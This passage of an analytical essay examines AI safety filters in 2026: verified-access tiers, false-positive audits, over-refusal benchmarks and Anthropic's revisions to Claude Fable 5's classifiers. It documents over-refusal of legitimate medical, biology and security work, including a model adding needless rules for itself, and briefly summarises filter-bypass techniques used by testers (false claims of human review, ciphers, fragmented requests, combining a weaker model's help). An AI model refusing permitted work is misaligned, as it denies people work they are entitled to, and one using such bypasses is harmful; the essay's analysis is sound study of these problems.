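Nobody can easily check that verified users are as harmless as the table assumes. At the assumed rate of one harmful conversation in a million, 1,000 people having ten conversations each per day would produce one about every 100 days. The developer could need years to learn whether the true rate was one in a million or ten in a million. A single stolen login could also make the assumed rate far too low. If a thief used one of the 1,000 accounts for ten harmful conversations a day, about 1 in 1,000 of the group's conversations would be harmful, ten times the rate among ordinary users, and the group has a looser filter. A lent account would have the same effect, and thieves have a good reason to target verified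 accounts.

Real credentials don't guarantee a harmless purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic described scientists who had used Claude for what it considered possible bioweapon research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one of them used an automatically generated account and connected from an unsupported region through computers in the United States. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. A developer that had verified only the platform would have known little about the person making each request.

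Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* mentions work to make bird flu more dangerous and an atlas of toxins from venom. Anthropic banned the accounts and is using the findings to improve its safeguards. The venom atlas resembles the snake-venom research behind the blood pressure drug captopril, and a qualified toxicologist could presumably have passed an identity check. A degree in virology is evidence that someone has a reason to ask about viruses, but it also means they could do more with the answer.

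### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access, which gave approved professionals looser filters on Opus and Sonnet models. In Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published in August 2026, the company promised to add more dual-use work and access to Mythos. On October 6 it combined the program with Project Glasswing and divided it into three tiers. This is how they stood by December:

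| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| **Who can apply** | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| **Number of users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
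| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews were taking longer | None |

Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. The program also requires data retention, with exceptions for some customers.

Many of the other requirements address stolen and lent accounts. Defense Access requires organizations to use a second proof of identity at login and to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to connect, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it bans long-lived keys and requires a phishing-resistant login method, which a fake website can't capture. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. In the two higher tiers, an organization that exceeds its user limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within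 the limit. Every administrator counts as a user.

Approval doesn't always switch on the looser settings. In many products an administrator first has to assign them to the right people, and Anthropic advises approved users who are still blocked to check that this has been done. Unassigned settings may explain some of the complaints in April that Claude had ignored approved exemptions. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters also still block some work that a tier allows.

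OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), admits that restrictions have created friction for people acting in good faith. Individuals can verify their identity online, and companies can request access for a whole team.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, which it illustrated with two requests. The first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web technology. Standard GPT-5.5 either flagged the request or declined to write the exploit and offered to help with detection. With Trusted Access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website, which GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined to do. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built the attack and successfully tried it on a test server.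 OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't measure how consistently the models follow the policy.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The company initially offered it as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. Part of the difference in what each group of users can do therefore comes from the model's training, which moving a filter's threshold does not change.

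Anthropic has a separate program for biology. In September 2026 it said it had worked with the US government on a way to give scientists access to the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1, and that enrollment would open soon. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites researchers to apply through what is now called the Life Sciences Verification Program. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so comparing them can show how much the public filter reduces performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The small difference is reassuring for scientists in general, but it is weak evidence about the effect on virologists, whose tasks may make up a tiny part of the test.

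### What the CyScenarioBench results measure

Anthropic tested its new cyber tiers with CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results:

| Setting | Trials | Blocked | Successful |
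|---|---|---|---|
| **No verified access** | 50 | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| **Defense Access** | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| **Red Team Access** | 50 | 0 | 34 |

The 34 successes are a 68% success rate, almost the same as the 67.6% that Opus 5.5 achieves without safeguards. ETV Bharat reports that the results give Anthropic confidence that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders.

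The test supports a narrower claim, that blocking on these ten challenges differs greatly between settings. Anthropic's rules prohibit both ordinary users and Defense Access members from carrying out attacks of this kind, so the 96 blocks in the first two rows are correct under those rules. The four successes under Defense Access look like attacks the classifier should have blocked. Because five attempts at the same challenge are not independent, all four may have come from one challenge that the classifier handles badly.

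None of the tasks measures how often Anthropic blocks defenders by mistake. A malware analyst with Defense Access reads hostile code and writes rules to detect it, but doesn't carry out a multistage attack. The table would look exactly the same if the filter blocked half of all malware analysis. If the filter blocked everything below the Red Team tier that mentioned computer security, the table would differ only in the four trials that got through.

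The test gives some information about false positives under Red Team Access, because penetration testing is allowed there. But no blocks in 50 independent trials would still be consistent with a true false-positive rate of almost 6%, or about 26% if each challenge counts as only one independent case. To measure false positives under Defense Access, Anthropic would have to run ordinary defensive jobs from start to finish and count how many the filter interrupts.

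Complaints about such work continued after Opus 5.5 came out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that users found the model blocking reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program works without its original code. Malware analysts do this every day, as do people who copy games. Either a rule against copying games or a cyber filter that wrongly flags legitimate work could stop an analyst's session, and the analyst would find it hard to tell which one did.

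### Delays, exclusions and identity checks

Defense Access covers incident response, but its two-day wait, though short for a research project, is very long for a company whose network is under attack. A company that applies only after a break-in may lack the looser settings when it most needs them. Penetration testing firms wait longer, and their first approval covers only work on their own systems. Most of their work is for clients, and that requires a second approval, which is meant to take about a week.

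Anthropic gives qualifying applicants the lower tier while it reviews the rest. Its public models also remain available for reviewing code, fixing known flaws and sorting security alerts. These measures help a security team that mainly defends its own network, but a firm that sells simulated attacks can't do its main work with Defense Access.

Individuals can't get beyond Defense Access. A freelance tester could register a company, but a small firm without a recognized accreditation must be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and provide evidence of recent work for a client. Open-source maintainers and independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, and in August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security work, but neither helps freelance penetration testers.

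Verification can even increase false positives for professionals who remain unverified. Suppose a service receives 10,000 security conversations a day, 50 of them harmful. If 80% of the harmless ones move to a verified program and no attackers do, 1,990 harmless conversations remain, along with all 50 harmful ones. The harmful share rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%, and under the cost formula a flag then requires only a fifth as much evidence. A developer that recalibrated its public filter for this traffic would block unverified professionals more often than it did before the program. It should therefore track their false positives separately.

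Foreign organizations face an additional difficulty because Anthropic's access decisions take into account the laws where an organization operates, the risk that someone could divert the technology, and the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but an honest company cannot change its country's laws. Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, which may worry companies that protect another country's power grid.

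Anthropic gives access to organizations outside the United States. In June it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it promises that future expansions will also include organizations overseas. The company says it is working with the US government to make more overseas organizations eligible for Specialized Access. Figures on approvals and refusals by country and size of organization would show how widely it grants access.

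Identity checks deter some people who would qualify. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Some security researchers publish under pseudonyms because criminals or governments might retaliate against them, and they may not want to give an AI company a record that links their name to their work. OpenAI argues that broader access depends on knowing who is using a model, which systems they are testing and whether they have permission. An ID check establishes only who the user is. In February, OpenAI said its goal was for very few users to need to join its program, relying mainly on checks of individual requests instead. Fewer people would then have to hand over documents, but the classifier would need to make far fewer mistakes on security work.

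## Auditing false positives

A developer can learn from professionals' reports which kinds of mistakes its filter makes, but it needs an audit to learn how often the filter makes them. In an audit, qualified people judge a random sample of flags.

### From a definition to a rate

An audit has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as harmless, using the rules in force when the filter raised the flags.
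2. Choose what to count, such as requests, conversations or users, and find the total for the period.
3. Draw flags at random from the full log, before reviewers or software have sorted them.
4. Have qualified people judge each flag without seeing the classifier's score or one another's verdicts.
5. Calculate the rate and its margin of error.
6. Break the false flags down by profession, language and product, and trace their causes.

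The filter in the running example flags about 5,100 of a day's million conversations. Suppose auditors sample 400 of these and judge 388 harmless.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of flags that are false** | 97% | 94.8% to 98.3% |
| **False flags a day** | 4,950 | 4,840 to 5,010 |
| **False-positive rate** | 0.49% | 0.48% to 0.50% |
| **Correct flags a day** | 150 | 90 to 260 |

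The same false positives make up 97% of all flags and 0.49% of all harmless conversations, so readers need to know which denominator a published "error rate" uses to interpret it.

The false-positive rate is so precise because nearly every flag is false. The developer could have worked out that the rate was at most 0.51% before anyone read a flag, since 5,100 flags can't contain more than 5,100 mistakes. Reading the flags is useful mainly for finding out who is affected and why.

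The number of correct flags is much less certain, because it depends on only the 12 conversations that the judges labelled harmful. If the judges mistake 2% of harmless conversations for harmful ones, about 8 of those 12 are actually harmless. A second expert should read all 12, mixed with some that the judges labelled harmless.

The definition of a false positive can change the result more than chance does. Suppose 90 of the 388 harmless conversations involve low-risk security work that the developer blocks on purpose as a safety margin. If the auditors counted those flags as correct, the share of flags counted as false would fall from 97% to 74.5%, and the false-positive rate would fall from 0.49% to 0.38%. The developer should publish the safety-margin blocks separately, because users lose the same work whether or not the block is deliberate.

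The rate also depends on whether an audit counts conversations or requests. If the average conversation contains five requests and the filter stops only one of them in each flagged conversation, a rate of 0.49% of conversations is only about 0.1% of requests. An audit that counts flags could also count the same mistake several times. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that users who switch back to Fable after a fallback may set off the filter again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

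The same article explains that the filter checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Auditors therefore need to see all of it, not just what the user typed.

### Who is affected and why

If 160 of the 400 sampled flags are false flags on security work, the filter makes about 2,040 such mistakes a day. To calculate the false-positive rate for security work, the auditors also need the total number of security conversations, flagged or not. With 10,000 a day, as in the earlier example, the rate is about 20%, with an interval from 18% to 23%.

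The sample gives much less precise estimates for small groups. Suppose a language with 1,000 conversations a day accounts for five of the false flags. The estimated rate is about 6%, but the interval runs from 3% to 15%. The auditors can narrow it by reading extra flags in that language, as long as they give those flags less weight when they calculate the overall rate.

An average refusal rate can hide differences between languages, even when refusals are rare. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often four models explicitly refused medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 2% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili, and none in English or German. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall. The Zulu figure represents only eight refusals, which is enough to justify a closer look at Zulu but too few for a precise estimate.

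The auditors then look for the cause of each false flag. The 388 might divide like this:

| Cause | False flags in the sample | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack terms in defensive work** | 140 | New training examples |
| **Deliberate safety margin** | 90 | A more precise classifier, or a narrower margin |
| **Alarming text in a file or search result** | 85 | Training examples with long attachments |
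| **Language the classifier handles poorly** | 45 | Examples in that language |
| **No clear cause** | 28 | More investigation |

The developer can use this breakdown to estimate the effect of a repair. Eliminating all of the roughly 1,080 daily false flags caused by files and search results would lower the false-positive rate from 0.49% to 0.39%.

Anthropic describes a different kind of audit in the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1. It sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. It then compared how many of these sessions each newer model's filter would block. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

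Anthropic started from harmless sessions instead of flags, so it could measure the block rate on defensive work directly and compare several filters on the same material. The main weakness is that a language model chose the sessions. If it also tends to treat words such as "payload" as signs of harm, it will leave out the sessions that the filter is most likely to block by mistake, and the measured rate will be too low. Security professionals could judge a few hundred of the excluded sessions to show how serious this problem is.

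### Why misses need other methods

Auditors can find false positives by reading flagged conversations, because nearly all of them are harmless. Misses are harder to find because they are among the conversations that the filter passed. In the running example, about 995,000 conversations pass each day, and five of them are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of including even one of the five. To find one on average, auditors would have to read about 200,000 conversations, which would take about 16,600 hours at five minutes each.

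Even a sample of 10,000 with no harmful conversations would still be consistent with up to about 300 misses a day. With 95 harmful conversations caught, recall could then be anywhere between about 24% and 100%.

Auditors can improve their odds of finding misses by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold. In the bell-curve version of the example, the 12,400 highest-scoring conversations that passed would contain about three of the five misses, or roughly one in 3,800. That is more than 50 times the concentration in unflagged traffic as a whole, but still far too low for people to find the misses by reading alone, so a slower, stronger classifier has to sort the conversations first. This method also overlooks successful jailbreaks that give a harmful request a very low score.

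Test cases with known correct verdicts are more practical. If the filter catches 285 of 300 planted harmful conversations, its estimated recall is 95%, with an interval from 92% to 97%. This estimate applies only to the planted cases, because real attackers may write differently, and they change their wording when an attempt fails.

Red teams, people or programs that attack the filter on purpose, adapt their attacks. In Anthropic's automated version, the attacking model can call the protected model up to 400 times, is told when the filter blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. An automatic check determines whether the attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting the files in a test directory. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. Such tests can show what a persistent attacker might achieve, but they can't measure the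 share of harmful live traffic that the filter misses, because nobody knows how many real attackers behave like the simulated one.

### The 5%, 85% and 60% figures

Anthropic has published three widely repeated figures on how often Fable's filters act. They measure different things, and the company has described two of them in more than one way.

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What it published about misses |
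|---|---|---|
| **Under 5%, June 2026** | Sessions in which a classifier triggered, rightly or wrongly | Results of attempted jailbreaks, but no miss rate |
| **85% fewer, August 2026** | Biology-related fallbacks in its own tests | A statement that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content |
| **85% fewer, September 2026** | Flags on benign elementary biology and medical questions | No miss rate |
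| **60% fewer, September 2026** | Cyber false positives in one passage, all cyber interventions per Claude Code session in another | Recall on a test set, apparently close to 100% |

The first figure, from Anthropic's launch announcement, is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive, because it also includes correct blocks. If harmful use is rare, most of the affected sessions were probably harmless. But Fable 5's launch rule covered most biology and chemistry, so auditors who applied it strictly would call many of those flags correct.

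The "under 5%" average also includes everyone who never asked about biology or security, so a doctor could not have used it to predict how often the model would refuse medical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (July 2026) reports refusals on five of eight biomedical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On medical exam questions, refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors. On a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused nearly all cases of inborn metabolic disease but answered far more cases of autoimmune disease in adults.

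The August and September versions of the 85% figure are worded similarly but can describe quite different filters. Suppose the launch filter produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 900 on elementary questions and 100 on professional research, and the number on research then stayed the same. If total fallbacks fell by 85%, 150 would remain, and fallbacks on elementary questions would have fallen by about 94%. If only fallbacks on elementary questions fell by 85%, 235 would remain, and the total would have fallen by about 77%.

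Press accounts blurred the difference. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* described an 85% cut in "blocked questions". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical or biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. Anthropic still sent virology research questions to its Opus models, but a virologist could easily take Axios' wording to include her own work.

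The 60% figure has a similar problem. In its September announcement, Anthropic applied it to false positives in the summary but to all interventions per Claude Code session further down. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two percentages would normally differ unless nearly all interventions were false positives or correct blocks fell by the same proportion.

Part of the reduction also comes from the new rule that allows searching for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs. For example, if 30 of every 100 earlier interventions had stopped searches that are now allowed, the rule would account for half of the 60% reduction. The other half would come from a drop in the remaining interventions from 70 to 40, or about 43%. Anthropic has not published this breakdown.

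The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. In June, Anthropic had added a classifier that flagged more harmless coding. The announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", so the baseline probably includes that increase. If, for example, the classifier raised interventions from 100 to 125, a 60% cut would leave 50, which is 50% below the launch level.

None of these reductions means much without a matching figure for misses. In the bell-curve example, a developer could cut false flags by 86%, from 5,000 to 700 a day, just by raising the threshold, but recall would fall from 95% to 85%, tripling the number of missed harmful conversations. I would expect a retrained classifier to do better than this, but the 85% reduction in false flags alone can't show that it did.

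Anthropic gave no number for misses in biology. For cyber, the system card reports recall on a set of harmful examples covering both prohibited and high-risk uses, and says Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test. That is good evidence that the new filter still catches plain examples of its targets. But a test on which a filter scores close to 100% can't reveal small losses, or losses on unusual attacks. In June, by contrast, Anthropic gave a block rate for Amazon's technique but no figure for the extra harmless requests it expected to flag.

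Anthropic evidently measures false positives in more detail than it publishes. When Fable blocks a request before answering, the company charges for it only if the block came from the classifiers for biology, AI development or distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic says these categories have its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't give the rates. A low rate in biology is also easier to achieve when the rules still forbid much professional biology, because blocking that work then counts as correct.

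### Public over-refusal tests

Outsiders can't sample Anthropic's flags, but they can send harmless prompts to a model and count the refusals. Researchers call these refusals over-refusals and have built public tests for them since at least 2024.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known early tests for false positives. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, in ten categories, whose wording resembles something dangerous. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are harmless. Across 32 models, those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

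Both tests are now mainly of historical interest for leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent prompts from ten public collections to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated, so they leave little room to tell models apart. The tests also rank models differently. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares the rankings from several tests with the ranking from a newer test that generates its own questions. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, OR-Bench scored 0.60 and XSTest −0.16.

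A model can do well on such tests because its developer has trained it not to refuse requests just because they contain words like "kill". Professionals' requests pose a different problem because they often ask for the same thing an attacker would want. Jordan found that most of the requests that models still refused in the public tests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or text to send. When 265 of these were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263. A penetration tester usually needs the code, so a test made up of requests for explanations would greatly understate how often a filter wrongly blocks her requests.

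Some newer tests come closer to real work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses 2,390 prompts from an American college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Models were more likely to refuse defensive requests when the prompt contained terms such as "exploit" and "payload" or when the user stated that the work was authorized. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models used for criminal law were also more likely to refuse when the prompt invoked legal authority. An honest explanation can therefore make a false positive more likely, and a test that leaves out such explanations will not detect this.

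*RefusalBench* tests protein design with 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same task but target first a harmless human protein, then a protein from a serious pathogen, and then a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Weidener and colleagues asked 19 models each question five times in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

They also scored models with the Youden index, which here measures how well refusals separate dual-use prompts from benign ones, so a model gains nothing by refusing everything. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. This supports users' complaints in April 2026 that Opus 4.7 was blocking work in structural biology.

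The test probably measured Anthropic's filters more than its models. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% had the same safety-policy code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a few standard refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model.

The main weakness of *RefusalBench* is that it labels prompts by organism or toxin, not by the researcher's purpose. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might help detect or neutralize the toxin, so a refusal that improves a model's score could be a false positive for someone developing an antidote. The benign group is also small, with 47 prompts. A model that refused none of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 6% on similar prompts. Repeating each prompt five times does little to reduce this uncertainty, because it adds little information about other prompts.

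Results for the newest models depend heavily on the subject. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested models on 610 conversations about mental health. Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians. Fable 5 refused three (0.5%), all about Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions. None of the other 18 models refused any. The July study of Fable 5 found much higher rates, from 8.0% to 99.4%, but it covered more biology and predated the August update.

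Anthropic tests its models for over-refusal with benign prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% with the instructions used on Claude.ai. Anthropic ran this test without its production filters, so the results are useful evidence about the model's training but don't show how often users will be blocked. Fable 5, for example, refused only 0.01% without a system prompt, at a time when its filters were frustrating biologists and programmers.

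The test does have one feature that the published filter figures mostly lack, which is that Anthropic reports both errors:

| Fable 5.1 without production filters | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| **No system prompt** | 0% | 94.67% |
| **Claude.ai system prompt** | 0.34% | 99.53% |

With the instructions, Anthropic refused about 1 harmless request in 300 on these prompts and reduced unsafe answers by about 90%. A similar table showing both effects for the biology filter, before and after August, would answer most of the questions that the 85% figure leaves open.

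### Outside checks

The best-documented outside tests of safety filters are attempts to get past them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their testers found that they could bypass an early classifier by falsely claiming human review, and could hide harmful requests with ciphers and scattered fragments of text. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the whole system. The US center also tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards in June 2026 and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Neither account mentions measuring false positives.

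Private testers of Fable 5.1 concentrated on the same problem. Trajectory Labs sent it over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours. Its testers got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they built one by combining Fable's harmless-looking answers with help from a weaker model. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and reported that refusals were "consistently restrictive in cyber tasks". That is a good result for resistance to attack, but a false-positive audit would need to check what else the filter refuses. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information for only 2 of 100 dual-use questions. Such questions also have legitimate uses, and the test doesn't measure what legitimate users lose when they can't get answers.

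Governments and companies have good reason to test for misses first, because one serious miss could matter more than thousands of false alarms. But also testing for false positives would take little extra work. Anthropic gave the government testers early versions of its filters, set-ups with and without protection, and direct access to classifier scores. With the same access, the testers could run a few thousand harmless requests collected from hospitals, laboratories and security teams, and publish the block rate for each profession. Nobody would need to read customers' conversations.

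The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model. Article 15 requires all but the smallest online platforms and other intermediaries that moderate content to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Very large platforms and search engines must break these indicators down by official EU language and pay for an independent audit every year. The language breakdown is especially useful because without it, a platform could hide poor performance in Maltese behind good performance in English.

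It is less clear how far these duties apply to AI safety filters. The act defines content moderation as dealing with material that users provide, which fits a prompt better than a model's answer. The European Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine may force a decision in 2027. The act also doesn't prescribe a formula for the error rate, so a company with the filter in the running example could correctly report either 97% or 0.49%.

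## Changing a filter after launch: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

A developer that finds its filter too strict or too loose has to change it while people are using it, and fixing one kind of error can make the other worse. The developer can change the rules, the training data, the threshold, the action that a flag triggers, or who gets access. Anthropic made nearly all of these changes for Claude Fable 5 between June and November 2026. Because it explained most of them publicly, this is the best-documented case of a developer changing a filter after launch.

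| Date | Pressure | What Anthropic changed | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 9** | Wish to release quickly, fear of misuse | Rules and threshold: almost all biology blocked, wide cyber margin | Many false positives, accepted in advance |
| **June 10** | Anger at a hidden safeguard | Action: a visible fallback instead | Users could see the errors, which Anthropic warned might increase |
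| **June 12** | US export controls | Access: the model switched off for everyone | Every harmless request failed |
| **July 1** | The reported bypass | Training data: a new classifier | Fewer misses for one technique, more false flags in coding |
| **August 7** | Complaints about biology | Rules and training data | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks, no figure for misses |
| **September 1** | Complaints from developers | Rules and classifier | About 60% fewer cyber interventions |
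| **November 9** | Continuing complaints | Probably the classifier | About 55% fewer blocks, with robustness said to be unchanged |

### A cautious launch

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic's newest models did better than specialized protein models, although the company had not trained them for the task. Gene therapists use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the ability to make these predictions could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

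Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. It also designed the cyber filter to cover offensive work in general, and doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Testing before launch focused mainly on harmful requests that the filters failed to catch. Outside testers competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another tester made single harmful requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

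Anthropic said it expected false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, calling the settings "deliberately more conservative". She told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had wanted to safely make the model generally available "as soon as we could".

Complaints began on launch day. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tried Fable 5 on routine incident response, detection and basic forensics. He told CSO Online (*Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks*, 2026) that the system had passed this work to Opus 4.8. Other users objected to the hidden safeguard on AI research, and Anthropic withdrew it on June 10, according to Infobae.

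### Nineteen days offline

On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned that Amazon researchers had reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

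Switching a model off is equivalent to setting its filter to block every conversation. In the running example, it would stop the five harmful conversations a day that the filter misses, along with about 995,000 harmless ones that the filter lets through. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

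Anthropic's own tests suggest that the bypass was minor and that blocking the technique denies attackers very little. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration. But the comparison came from a review conducted after the order, so it doesn't show that the government was unreasonable to act first.

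Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false flags in routine coding and debugging. The harm prevented probably doesn't justify this on its own. Suppose 300,000 of the running example's daily conversations involve programming, and an added classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, or 1,500 a day. If missing a harmful conversation is as bad as 1,400 false flags, the classifier has to stop about one more harmful conversation a day to justify them. If attackers could get nine tenths of the same help from a weaker model, a miss is only a tenth as bad, and the classifier has to stop about 11 more a day.

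The practical alternative in June, though, was a model that nobody could use, and 1,500 extra false flags are a small drawback compared with restoring 995,000 harmless conversations. The new classifier therefore makes more sense as a way to get Fable 5 back online than as a defence against attackers. Anthropic says government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which also suggests that the technical gap between them was small.

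Anthropic prepared for later bypasses too. It promised to start preliminary repairs as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible jailbreaks. These measures all address jailbreaks the filter fails to catch, and Anthropic's only promise about false positives was to keep refining the classifier.

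### Narrowing the filters

The Next Web reported that by August the broad biology filter had become a running joke and some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic responded on August 7 with the new rules and retrained classifier.

Anthropic had also changed the model that answers after a biology flag, from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. A stronger fallback model gives better answers to users who are still flagged by mistake, but it doesn't reduce the number of false positives. It also gives more help to harmful users who are correctly flagged, so the developer has to check that the new model is still weak enough. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was weaker than Fable 5 in biology. For cyber requests it kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback, even for Fable 5.2 in November.

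Anthropic also faced commercial pressure in September. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic retrained the cyber filter and changed a rule to let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs still went to Opus models.

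Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 system card that the new filter produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, so by its own count the September change more than offset the false positives it added in June. Anthropic still kept a wider safety margin than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was more capable in cyber work. The new rule also allows much of what the bypass had obtained in June. Less than three months after the government acted on that report, any user could openly ask Fable to find vulnerabilities in source code, though not to write exploits for them.

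Anthropic kept strong cyber and biology safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives these safeguards as the reason Anthropic can offer the model to everyone. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks belonged to these two groups, cyber made up about three quarters of the Fable 5.1 total (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). The main forbidden tasks were much the same as in September, so most of the drop probably came from a better classifier.

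Together, the published reductions are large. About 15 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch would remain after August, and nine after November. About 40 of every 100 cyber interventions before September would remain after that month's change, and 16 after November. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic counted different things in different products. Le Goff points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that the November figure describes the company's own trials and doesn't tell a user how likely a particular request is to trigger the filter. He also mentions an independent test in which Fable 5.2 was asked for a plan to secure an application and passed the request to Opus 4.8, although such work is plainly defensive.

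A looser filter would not have resolved some of the complaints that autumn. For the excessive caution that Edwin Arbus described in November, Anthropic advised users to ask Claude to review the rules it had made for itself and drop the unnecessary ones.

### The dispute over broad blocking

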